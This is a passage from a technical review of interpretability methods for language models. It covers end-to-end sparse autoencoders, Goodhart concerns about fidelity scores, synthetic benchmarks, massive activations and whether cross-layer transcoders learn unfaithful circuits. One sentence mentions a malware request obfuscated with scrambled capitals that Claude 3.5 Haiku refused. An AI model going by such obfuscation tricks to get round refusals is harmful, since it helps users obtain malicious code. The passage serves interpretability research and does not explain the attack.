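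That direction mainly separates the first token of a text, where activations are very large, from later tokens. The KL-plus-downstream SAE preserved an activation's component in this direction almost perfectly at the first token, with a correlation of 0.996 between input and output, but the correlation fell to 0.262 at other positions. The local SAE preserved the component at all positions.

To test whether the network's outputs depended on the component, they replaced it at each position after the first with its value from a different text. This changed the outputs by only 0.01 nats, less than replacing any other of the 30 highest-variance directions did. The local SAE had used hundreds of features partly to represent a quantity whose exact value hardly affects GPT-2's predictions.

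Like coordinate a in the earlier example, this direction has a large variance and little effect on the output. Dropping it makes the dictionary tidier and loses almost nothing if the goal is to explain GPT-2's predictions on web text, but if the goal is to inventory what the activations contain, it removes their largest source of variation. The SAE might have kept the direction if the downstream term had been given a larger coefficient. The residual stream carries a component forward unless a later layer cancels it, so this term should penalize dropping the direction, but Braun and colleagues set its coefficient to 0.05 at layer 10, compared with 2.5 at layers 2 and 6.

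### The Goodhart objection

Before this work, researchers used the loss increase to judge SAEs trained on a different objective. Braun and colleagues train on a closely related measure, and they raise the objection from Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They answer that interpretability researchers *should* prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance. If that is the goal, researchers are right to optimize directly for KL divergence and downstream reconstruction.

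The answer works for someone who wants a compact description of whatever affects the outputs, but it is less useful to someone who treats the score as evidence that the features are the network's own. A local SAE isn't trained on the outputs, so if the network still predicts well with the SAE's reconstructions, that is some evidence that the SAE captured what matters. A KL-only SAE is trained directly for a good score, so its score doesn't provide the same evidence. In the paper, the KL-only SAE scored well on loss but badly on later activations and agreement between seeds, neither of which it was trained on. Adding the downstream term fixed both, but later activations were then part of the training objective and could no longer serve as an independent check.

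Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, took features that were inactive on a given text, pushed the layer-6 activation along each feature's direction, and measured how far the outputs moved. KL-only features had the least effect of the three kinds. KL-plus-downstream features had less effect than local ones for small pushes, but the difference narrowed for larger ones. Lee and Heimersheim had expected the opposite, since features selected for their effect on outputs ought to move the outputs more. They suspect that KL-only features spread too evenly over all directions, including many that real activations rarely use. They also caution that comparing SAEs with equal numbers of active features may be unfair, because end-to-end SAEs explain more with the same number.

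In the same experiments, Lee and Heimersheim lengthened each reconstruction error without changing its direction. For both types of end-to-end SAE, the outputs barely changed at first, then changed sharply once the error reached a length of about 50. By comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. The second-order formula for KL divergence would predict roughly this pattern, since training moves the error into directions where small changes barely affect the outputs but doesn't limit the effect of larger changes.

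Braun and Sharkey, who co-wrote the end-to-end paper, have since worked on a training objective that is harder to satisfy by accident. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into simple components. On each input, only a few components should be necessary, and the outputs should stay the same when any combination of the others is removed, including combinations chosen adversarially to change the outputs the most. The method was more robust than end-to-end transcoders when the test replaced parts of the network in a different way from the training. The transcoders' weakness is the kind that Goodhart's law would suggest for a dictionary fitted to one particular output test, although the network was small, with four layers and 67 million parameters.

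### What a short fine-tune can fix

End-to-end training is expensive. Each step has to run the network with and without the SAE and then pass gradients back through it, whereas a local SAE can train on stored activations in shuffled order. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, asked how much of the benefit would survive if the outputs came in only at the end. He trained SAEs on squared error and switched to a combined loss for the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical run:

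½ ( ‖x − x̂‖² + α KL )

Karvonen's loss, unlike those of Braun and colleagues, includes the squared error at the SAE's own layer. Its two terms can differ in scale by a factor of 50 to 1,000, so Karvonen reset the weight α at every batch to make them equal.

The fine-tuning closed 20% to 50% of the gap between the network's original loss and its loss with the SAE in place. On Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, it did at least as well as end-to-end training in about half the time with 40, 80 or 160 active features, but it did worse with 20. With 160 features, training on squared error alone worked about as well as end-to-end training, which fits the earlier result that the two objectives converge as the activation error shrinks.

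Karvonen also tried a far more restricted correction, a low-rank adapter, which leaves a weight matrix frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. A rank-2 adapter can shift each feature's dictionary direction only within one plane that all the features share, yet it gave more than half the benefit of the full fine-tune. A small linear layer after the SAE gave about 60% of the benefit, and adding it to a full fine-tune gained almost nothing, so the methods seem to be correcting the same error. Karvonen doesn't identify the error, but it must be fairly simple.

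The two objectives differ less in these results than the GPT-2 comparison suggested. A rank-2 correction could hardly have recovered so much if squared error had mostly picked the wrong features. At least half the gap remained after fine-tuning, and full end-to-end training usually did no better, so most of the loss increase probably comes from the limit on active features and would occur under either objective.

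But SAEs with similar losses can have different features. Karvonen tested his SAEs on SAEBench, which measures how useful an SAE's features are. Fine-tuning made ReLU SAEs better at detecting known concepts with single features and at changing one fact about an entity without disturbing others, but worse at removing a misleading cue from a classifier. The scores of TopK SAEs changed less, and some moved in the opposite direction. SAEs trained end to end from the start had cross-entropy scores similar to those of the fine-tuned SAEs but did notably worse on several of the tests.

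Karvonen offers two explanations for that last result. The first is that end-to-end training can't shuffle activations, so each batch contains many related tokens, which may harm the features. Larger batches should have reduced this problem, but going from 2 sequences per batch to 32 made little difference in a fine-tuning test. The second is that end-to-end features reflect the network's computation more faithfully, but that computation is too messy to score well on the benchmark. The instability across seeds on GPT-2 is evidence against the second explanation for KL-only SAEs, though Karvonen's end-to-end SAEs were also trained on squared error and may be more stable.

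Large public collections now include SAEs fine-tuned on outputs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the collection on December 19 of that year. The SAEs were trained on squared error, and "a select few" were then briefly fine-tuned using Karvonen's balanced loss with an added setting for the relative weight of the KL term.

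### Gradients, and changing the network instead

An SAE trained on squared error can also take account of outputs in how it selects features. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) first pushed GPT-2's activations in random directions and found that the size of a push only weakly predicted how much GPT-2's loss changed. The effect could vary a thousandfold with the direction of the push. The gradient g, the rate at which the loss changes with each coordinate of the activation, was generally a better predictor, especially for small pushes.

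Their gradient SAE is a TopK SAE that ranks features by

zᵢ (1 + β |dᵢ · g|)

with β = 100,000. Suppose one feature has a strength of 5 and a |dᵢ · g| of 0.00001, and another has a strength of 1 and a |dᵢ · g| of 0.0002. Ordinary TopK would prefer the first. The gradient SAE scores them 5 × 2 = 10 and 1 × 21 = 21, and prefers the second.

Compared with ordinary TopK SAEs, gradient SAEs had about the same reconstruction error and slightly better loss. The larger difference was in steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations to change what the model writes. On average, a gradient-SAE feature raised the probability of its associated tokens more than five times as much. The strongest features were about equally strong in both kinds of SAE, but the gradient SAE had fewer features that did nothing. For this reason, Olmo and colleagues don't think the difference is an instance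 of Goodhart's law, in which the features would have unnaturally strong effects.

The gradient is computed from the prediction loss, which depends on the token that actually came next. The features chosen to describe an activation therefore depend partly on information the network didn't have when it produced that activation.

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted a frozen SAE into a network, added low-rank adapters to the network's layers, and trained only the adapters to minimize the KL divergence from the original outputs. This closed 30% to 55% of the loss gap caused by inserting the SAE, for a range of SAEs on Gemma models. The method reached a given loss 2 to 20 times faster than training an end-to-end SAE, although on Llama-3.2-1B the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss. With seven SAEs inserted at once into Llama-3.1-8B,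 the adapters reduced the loss from 7.83 to 2.78 nats.

Here, training on KL divergence brought the activations slightly closer to the original network's instead of moving them further away. An adapter on just the first layer after the SAE achieved 88% of the improvement, which again suggests a simple error near the SAE. The drawback, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the SAE now belongs to a modified network. That may be acceptable for studying how models work in general, but an auditor usually has to explain the model people actually use.

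### Output-aware training in 2026

Newer methods tend to train for both activations and outputs. Hu and colleagues, whose transcoders model the difference between a base model and its reasoning-trained version, trained on KL divergence, on squared error at every layer, and on a "bridging" loss. The bridging loss takes one model's activations at a given layer, runs them through the remaining layers of the other, and compares the result with the target's outputs. This is done at every layer and in both directions. If a transcoder encoded information in a form that only later transcoders could use, its activations would produce the wrong outputs when run through the original's layers. The loss therefore discourages some of the ways that an SAE trained only on KL divergence can match the outputs without following the original computation. However, it covers only a single switch between the models,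 while 28 layers can be mixed in 2²⁸, or about 270 million, ways.

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) uses a third target, the properties that a linear probe (a simple regression) can predict from activations, such as the topic of a text. Deshpande proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and sparsity while each preserves a property that the other damages. The training loss therefore adds a term that penalizes changes in the best probes' predictions when the probes are trained on the reconstructions instead of the original activations.

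The new term gives low-variance directions more relative weight. In the simplified case he analyzes, dropping a direction with variance v adds v to the SAE's squared error but (v / (v + λ))² to the probe term, where λ is the strength of the penalty on the probe's weights. For variances of 100 and 1 and λ = 1, the increases are 100 and 1 under squared error, and about 0.98 and 0.25 under the probe term. The higher-variance direction still counts more, but the ratio falls from 100 to about 4. A researcher who knows which properties matter can also give them extra weight, which can reverse the order.

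The probe term can't be used alone, because rotating every activation would leave it at zero while making the reconstructions useless to the network's fixed later layers. Deshpande keeps the squared error to prevent this. On GPT-2 small, his SAEs reduced the damage to probes by 10.6% to 11.4% with no increase in reconstruction error. Their output KL on ordinary text was no worse, within a preset margin, but they did worse on a standard test of completing a sentence with the right person's name. On Pythia, probes restricted to a few SAE features did not improve.

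## Does a high fidelity score show that the features are the network's own?

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so researchers can't check an SAE's dictionary against one. But they can generate artificial activations from features they chose and count how many an SAE finds. They can also stop an SAE from learning properly and see whether its scores fall. Both tests suggest that a high fidelity score is weaker evidence than it seems that the features are the network's own.

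### Artificial activations with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated them as the true features. They made each artificial activation by combining about 20 of these directions at random strengths. They matched the SAEs to the data by giving them 3,200 dictionary directions and a target of 20 active features.

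They tested TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features across a batch instead of the number for each activation. Matryoshka requires nested parts of the dictionary to each reconstruct the activation on their own.

When all the features fired equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, even though each explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any dictionary direction (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). In a more realistic version, the most common features could fire about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. Each of the four designs explained about 71% of the variance in this version, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, mostly the most frequent ones.

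Explained variance can stay high despite the missing features because each feature contributes to it roughly in proportion to how often it fires. In this experiment, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings. Differences in frequency can't explain the equal-frequency result, though. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, many combinations of wrong directions probably come fairly close to any given activation.

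TopK's success shows that squared error and a sparsity limit can be enough to find the true features. But in the realistic version, nobody could have picked out the TopK dictionary by its explained variance.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used richer artificial data, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features were correlated, and some could fire only when a more general one did, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick features one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before picking the next, reconstructed the data best but recovered the features poorly. When the features were squeezed into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, although their reconstructions were poor.

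Korznikov and colleagues tested their own four designs on the same artificial data and got a different ranking, with TopK first on recovery and Matryoshka last. In their results, the designs that reconstructed better mostly recovered more features too. The two groups used different training setups and slightly different measures of recovery, so neither ranking is likely to be a fixed property of the designs. Explained variance only sometimes tracks recovery, and on a real network there is no direct way to tell whether it does.

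### Partly random dictionaries

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built three deliberately poor baselines:

- Frozen decoder: the dictionary directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns properly.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder's weights stay random, so training can change only the firing thresholds and the dictionary directions.

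They compared these with fully trained SAEs on three tests. The interpretability test again scores how well a language model can predict a feature's firing from a description. The probing test picks the feature most associated with a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how well it classifies texts, where 0.5 is chance. The editing test swaps feature strengths between words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

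The baselines scored close to the trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). However, these scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline did well on everything. The table shows BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features on Gemma-2-2B.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
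| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Behavioral fidelity didn't clearly separate the frozen baselines from trained SAEs either. By KL divergence and loss, the two fully frozen baselines were only modestly worse, and the soft-frozen baseline roughly matched a fully trained ReLU SAE.

A defender of SAEs can object that these baselines are less random than they sound. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a feature fires. The encoder determines this, and it is still trained in both decoder baselines. Freezing the encoder lowers the probing score to 0.64, and only about 30% of the features then score above 0.7 on interpretability.

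The soft-frozen decoder's directions can also move substantially during training. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, nearly every direction is close to perpendicular to a random start, so each "nearly random" direction can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature. This explains only part of the result, because when Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to 0.31, editing still scored 0.68 and probing 0.64.

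In 30 comparisons with frozen variants, trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. So training does help, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their paper as a critique of evaluation methods, not of SAEs as such. But a probing score of 0.72 is weak evidence of feature discovery if random directions can reach 0.69. With tens of thousands of features to pick from, some will match a concept by chance.

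A test might still rank trained SAEs correctly even if it gives poor ones a high score. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked this on 35 SAEs trained on artificial activations. Probing scores rose with feature recovery, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 for concepts built at least partly from features the SAEs had room to learn. But the scores stopped distinguishing between SAEs near the top of the scale. When the concept was a single feature, a 16-feature probe exceeded 99% accuracy for almost every SAE, although the SAEs' average cosine similarity with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

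Another SAEBench score, which measures how well SAEs help remove a misleading cue from a classifier, did much worse. It ranked a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Karvonen's finding that fine-tuning on outputs made ReLU SAEs worse at this task is therefore weak evidence about their features.

### One direction with most of the variance

Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Variance averages squared distances from the mean, so these rare values can dominate it. Suppose one activation in 1,000 has a value of 1,000 along some direction and the rest have a value of zero. The variance in that direction is about 1,000. If all the other directions together have a variance of 1, this direction accounts for 99.9% of the total variance.

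*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found shares of 70% to 99.9% in the middle layers of ten models. If the dominant direction holds a share w of the variance, then

unexplained (total) = w × unexplained (dominant direction) + (1 − w) × unexplained (everything else).

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is about 0.9989. The SAEs reconstructed the dominant direction almost perfectly but left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. That is only about 0.0011 × 0.33, or 0.04%, of the total variance, so their explained variance was 99.96%.

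Published dictionaries vary widely in how much they are affected. Outside the dominant direction, the unexplained share of variance was 1.02 to 1.05 times the reported share for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, about twice for Gemma Scope 2, and nearly 100 times for Qwen Scope. Excluding the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths reduced Qwen Scope's ratio to about 1.03, so anyone quoting explained variance should say whether they excluded such activations.

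The same direction distorts rankings of which features matter. Researchers often rank features by ablation, setting each to zero and measuring how much the loss rises. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in an SAE trained from another random seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random.

The symmetric pairs from the previous section explain this, since each seed may produce a different pair. If the pair for (1, 0) is (0.5, 0.866) and (0.5, −0.866), ablating the first feature leaves the second, so the activation loses half its length along (1, 0) and gains a large sideways component that the network never produced. Deleting only the sideways part of a top feature's contribution caused 88% to 100% as much damage as deleting the whole feature, so these features look important mainly because removing one breaks a cancellation.

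The paper's remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back unchanged to the reconstruction. The share of top-50 features with a match in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside the dominant direction fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models. The increase in loss from inserting the SAE fell by up to 44%. Qwen's reported explained variance could have risen by at most 0.04 percentage points, so an output measure is much more informative in this case.

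The new rankings were also more useful for changing behavior. No set of five features from the old top 50 could reliably switch Pythia-1.4B between "is" and "are", while sets from the new top 50 did so in 37.5% of cases.

However, the two Gemma-2 models never had the ranking problem, and the remedy didn't make dictionaries as a whole much more reproducible. The share of all features that recurred in another run stayed between 44% and 68%.

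### What the reconstruction leaves out

If the unexplained part of an activation were just noise, a dictionary could leave it out and still list all the features. Gurnee (2024) reported early evidence that suggested it was more than noise. Inserting an SAE's reconstruction raised the loss more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. But *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) recounts that the gap disappeared in later work that moved the activation along the difference between two real activations. The network hardly uses most directions, so a random one is probably a poor comparison. SAE errors seem to do about as much damage as other changes in directions the network does use.

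Engels and colleagues then tried to predict the error vector from the original activation with a linear map. A linear map should be able to predict errors caused by missing features. If the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains only (1, 0), the error is (0, 4), and a map that keeps only the second coordinate predicts it perfectly. Errors caused by mistakes in choosing among features should depend on the activation in a more complicated way.

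On Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, the linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. A similar regression predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the vector's squared length. In the middle layers, larger dictionaries had less linearly predictable error, but the remaining nonlinear error stayed about the same size at a fixed number of active features. New SAEs trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed it poorly and found features that were less interpretable, so Engels and colleagues suggest that it contains fewer features still to be learned. Even so, both kinds of error raised the loss in proportion to their size.

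The linear part need not consist of sparse features either, because any direction the SAE ignores would be linearly predictable, even one active on every token. Massive activations are a more specific cause of the error. On tokens that have them, standard SAEs in three models used about 63 of their 64 active features on directions at least partly aligned with the dominant one, which left almost no capacity for the rest of the activation. Removing the dominant direction reduced the error, but most of it remained.

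### The same scores from different features

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with references trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, the SAEs trained on 25 million tokens or more preserved the network's predictions about as well as the references. Even the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens had probing scores similar to those of the references.

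The features were much less similar. Ghosh and colleagues paired each feature with one in the reference dictionary twice, once by encoder weights and once by dictionary directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both methods gave the same partner and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7. For BatchTopK SAEs, the shared fraction was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, it was 28%, 41% and 47% at the same token counts. Looser matches can be meaningless. For example, one moderately similar pair matched a feature for cancer and other medical topics with a feature for mathematical expressions and code.

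It's unclear how much of the mismatch comes from having less data. Paulo and Belrose had already found that two SAEs trained on the *same* data from different seeds shared only about 30% of their features on Llama-3-8B. That was a different model, so the comparison is rough, but 29% may be close to what identical data would give. Ghosh and colleagues prove that training on less data leads to the same features in the long run only under certain conditions, one of which is that a single set of features minimizes the loss; if several sets fit equally well, more data can't determine which one an SAE learns.

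Defenders reply that the dictionaries may share subspaces even when their individual features differ. Gerasimov and colleagues reported in June 2026 that features that don't recur across dictionaries carry little of the signal needed for reconstruction or prediction, and that the subspaces these features span do recur. For example, one dictionary might contain (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but no feature in one has a cosine similarity above 2/3 with any feature in the other, so at a threshold of 0.7 none of them match.

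The massive-activation results fit Gerasimov's account once the dominant direction is removed, because the ten most important features then recurred at 1.4 to 2 times the rate of the dictionary as a whole. Before it was removed, the features with the largest effects were the least reproducible, but those effects came mostly from broken cancellations. A claim that some subspace affects the outputs may therefore hold across training runs even when its individual features don't recur, but a claim about a single feature, such as that the network has one for a particular concept, needs its own evidence that the feature recurs.

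Finding the same features in two SAEs doesn't prove that they are the network's own either, because SAEs trained on the same objective can share its biases. For example, squared error gives weight to high-variance directions even when they have little effect on the outputs.

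## Can a replacement model match the activations at every layer and still compute differently?

An SAE describes what an activation contains. To explain how a network reaches its answer, researchers also need to know how its layers turn one activation into the next, so they use transcoders. Olah thinks he and others underestimated how big a change it was to move from SAEs to transcoders. A poor choice of SAE features makes the computation harder to follow but doesn't misdescribe it. A transcoder models the computation itself, and it can have interpretable features and a low error on its training data while still computing its outputs differently from the network.

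### From transcoders to attribution graphs

Suppose one SAE feature is active before an MLP and another after it. The MLP's neurons are nonlinear, so the first feature's effect on the second depends on everything else in the activation. A transcoder replaces the MLP with features that each read one direction of the MLP's input and write one direction of its output. If a transcoder feature has a strength of 3 and writes along (0.6, 0.8), and a feature in a later layer reads along (1, 2), the first adds 3 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2) = 6.6 to the second's input, regardless of which other features are active.

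With a separate transcoder for each layer, one idea can turn into a long chain of features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. Their cross-layer transcoder merged the chain into features at layer 1, because its features can write to the MLP outputs of their own layer and every later one. The reconstruction at layer ℓ is

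ŷ_ℓ = Σ D_k→ℓ a_k, summed over layers k ≤ ℓ,

where a_k holds the feature strengths at layer k and D_k→ℓ holds the directions they write at layer ℓ. Training minimizes the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The largest version for their 18-layer model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and a normalized error of about 11.5%.

The replacement model uses these reconstructions in place of every MLP. Its errors compound because errors in early layers change the inputs to later ones. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model. They freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from the original run. At each layer and position, they also add an error term equal to the true MLP output minus the reconstruction. Every activation and output then matches the original exactly.

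This match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error term makes up for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. If the true output is 7 and the transcoder gives 5, the error term is 2. If the transcoder gives 0, the error term is 7, and the total is still correct. The error terms are also computed for a single input, so the local model behaves identically to the original only on that input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes.

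An attribution graph is a diagram of the local model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate next tokens. Each edge shows how much one node adds to another, like the 6.6 above, and a feature's input is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so researchers prune it. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behavior explained by 20%.

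Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a trace that reaches one stops there. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Freezing attention hides why the model attends to particular words. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that word.

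Ameisen and colleagues tested mechanistic faithfulness by comparing the effects of perturbations in the local replacement model and the original model. The effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4, but the discrepancies grew over further layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but did slightly worse on this test, especially on the size of the effects. Part of the error may arise because the local model freezes normalization, which would have limited the effects in the original model.

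### Agreement without the error terms

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues reported about 50% top-1 agreement for a replacement model without error terms. Barez and colleagues still cited that figure in November 2026.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a much higher rate of agreement, 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. That test was probably much easier, because it used 50 prompts for each stage of the memory tasks rather than a broad sample of difficult text. Any such rate is informative only without error terms, which guarantee a perfect match. The paper concludes that a poor replacement can't explain why one kind of circuit was absent at that scale. High agreement alone doesn't justify this conclusion, because a replacement model can reach the right token through a different computation.

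For image models, the results depend on how much researchers replace. *DifFRACT* (2026) tests the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] with transcoders in place of all 32 MLPs and no error terms. The new images kept the originals' composition, object placement and style, and differed mainly in textures, small objects and sharp edges. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), an image classifier stayed close to its usual accuracy when transcoders replaced only late layers, but became less accurate when they replaced every layer for all parts of the image.

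Newer work on language models often scores the attribution graph instead of the outputs. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from features and tokens rather than from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens. If every node in a chain gets 90% of its input from the previous node and 10% from an error node, completeness is 0.9 however long the chain is, but the replacement score falls from 0.9² = 0.81 for two steps to 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 for five.

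Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported in *Cross-Layer TopK* that a cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B had a completeness of 0.90 and a replacement score of 0.62, with 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs still unexplained. Shorter paths can raise the replacement score without improving the individual steps. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and their per-layer transcoders 0.37, although completeness was nearly the same, at 0.80 and 0.78. Shorter paths are an advantage if the network's own path is short, but if it's long, the transcoder gets a higher score by leaving out steps.

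### A feature that memorizes

Olah's toy network computes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input, which takes two ReLU neurons per coordinate:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x = −0.4, the two terms are 0 and 0.4. Most coordinates of a training input are zero, and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the network's own features.

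Olah then made a single input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the transcoder's training data. The network treats p like any other input, but the transcoder learned a new feature for it:

y += p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

With λ = 1 and b = 2, the input p gives p·x = 3, so the feature has a strength of 1 and writes exactly p. Three of the network's own features would have to be active to do this. If p makes up 5% of the data, the new feature reduces the average number of active features per input by 0.1 without increasing reconstruction error. The features that would normally handle those three coordinates had rotated so that they no longer fired on p.

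The mistake shows up when the input changes slightly. The network returns (0.9, 1, 1) unchanged. If only the memorizing feature is active, its strength is 2.9 − 2 = 0.9, and the transcoder returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) because it makes each output coordinate depend on all three input coordinates.

Such features form only when there is both repetition and sparsity pressure, and in Olah's experiments the product of the two determined how much the transcoder memorized. Such a feature would be correct if the network itself had memorized p. Language models' training text contains many repeated passages, and the models memorize some of them, so a memorizing feature in a real transcoder could either reflect the model's own memorization or be an artifact of training the transcoder. Olah presents this work as preliminary, to be taken with low confidence.

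His sorting argument suggests that a per-layer transcoder can't diverge very far, because it has only one nonlinear step before it must match the network again. A cross-layer transcoder also has to reproduce every layer's output, but it doesn't have to compute the second layer's output from the first layer's results.

### Skipping a layer

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a network by hand in which this freedom matters. The network computes

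(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

| a, b, c, d | e + f | g + h | i |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +1, −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +1, −1, +1, +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
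| +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four of them activated on the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final result. The other four activated on a false XOR and corrected the values for it. Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed both layers' outputs perfectly, but their second-layer feature took e, f, g and h as inputs, as the real neuron does.

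We can detect the shortcut by changing an intermediate value, as we did with the sorting algorithms. For the input (+1, −1, +1, −1), both e and g are 1. If we set e to 0 between the layers, the network computes i = ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0. The cross-layer transcoder still returns 1, because its first-layer features have already determined the output.

A lookup table usually needs more features than a step-by-step computation, so one might expect the sparsity penalty to discourage it. But the penalty counts active features, and a feature that is already active can write to more layers almost for free. With a TopK limit, the extra writing costs nothing. Ameisen and colleagues penalize each active feature by

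λ tanh(c ‖d‖ a),

where a is its strength and d joins its decoder directions for all layers into one long vector. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 at each of four layers, the length of d is √4 = 2. With c and a equal to 1, the penalty is tanh(2) ≈ 0.96 times λ. Four separate features, one per layer, would cost 4 × tanh(1) ≈ 3.05 times λ.

### Evidence from GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen3

If this incentive affects real dictionaries, cross-layer transcoders should have more of their features in early layers. In Lange and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained jointly in an otherwise matching setup had similar numbers of active features across layers.

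In graphs of Gemma-2-2B built with cross-layer transcoders, nearly all the contributions to the top output came from features in the first two layers. In graphs built with per-layer transcoders, the contributions were spread evenly across the layers. This comparison is weaker because the two sets of transcoders came from different teams and probably differ in more than their architecture.

The two kinds of graph also led to different explanations of how Gemma-2-2B completes the MIT software license, where "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph contained features for lists of present-tense verbs, which worked with features for forms of "sell". The verb-list features fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Moderately suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead. The cross-layer graph had no such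 features and made the completion look like pure memorization.

Lange and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't settle which graph is right. The model may complete the license by lookup, and the intermediate step may be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. The steering result shows that the direction can affect the output, but not that the model relies on it for this license. The cross-layer transcoder may also simply have missed one feature.

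Zhuo and colleagues found a milder version of the pattern in Qwen3-8B. Their method chooses the 360 strongest features across all 36 layers for each token. Layer 3 received an average of 13.8 features, more than its low reconstruction error seemed to justify, and the last layer received only 0.9. But layer 16 received the most, 14.4, and across layers 5 to 27 the allocation closely followed how hard each layer was to reconstruct. The transcoder may still use shortcuts, but most of its features are not in the first layer.

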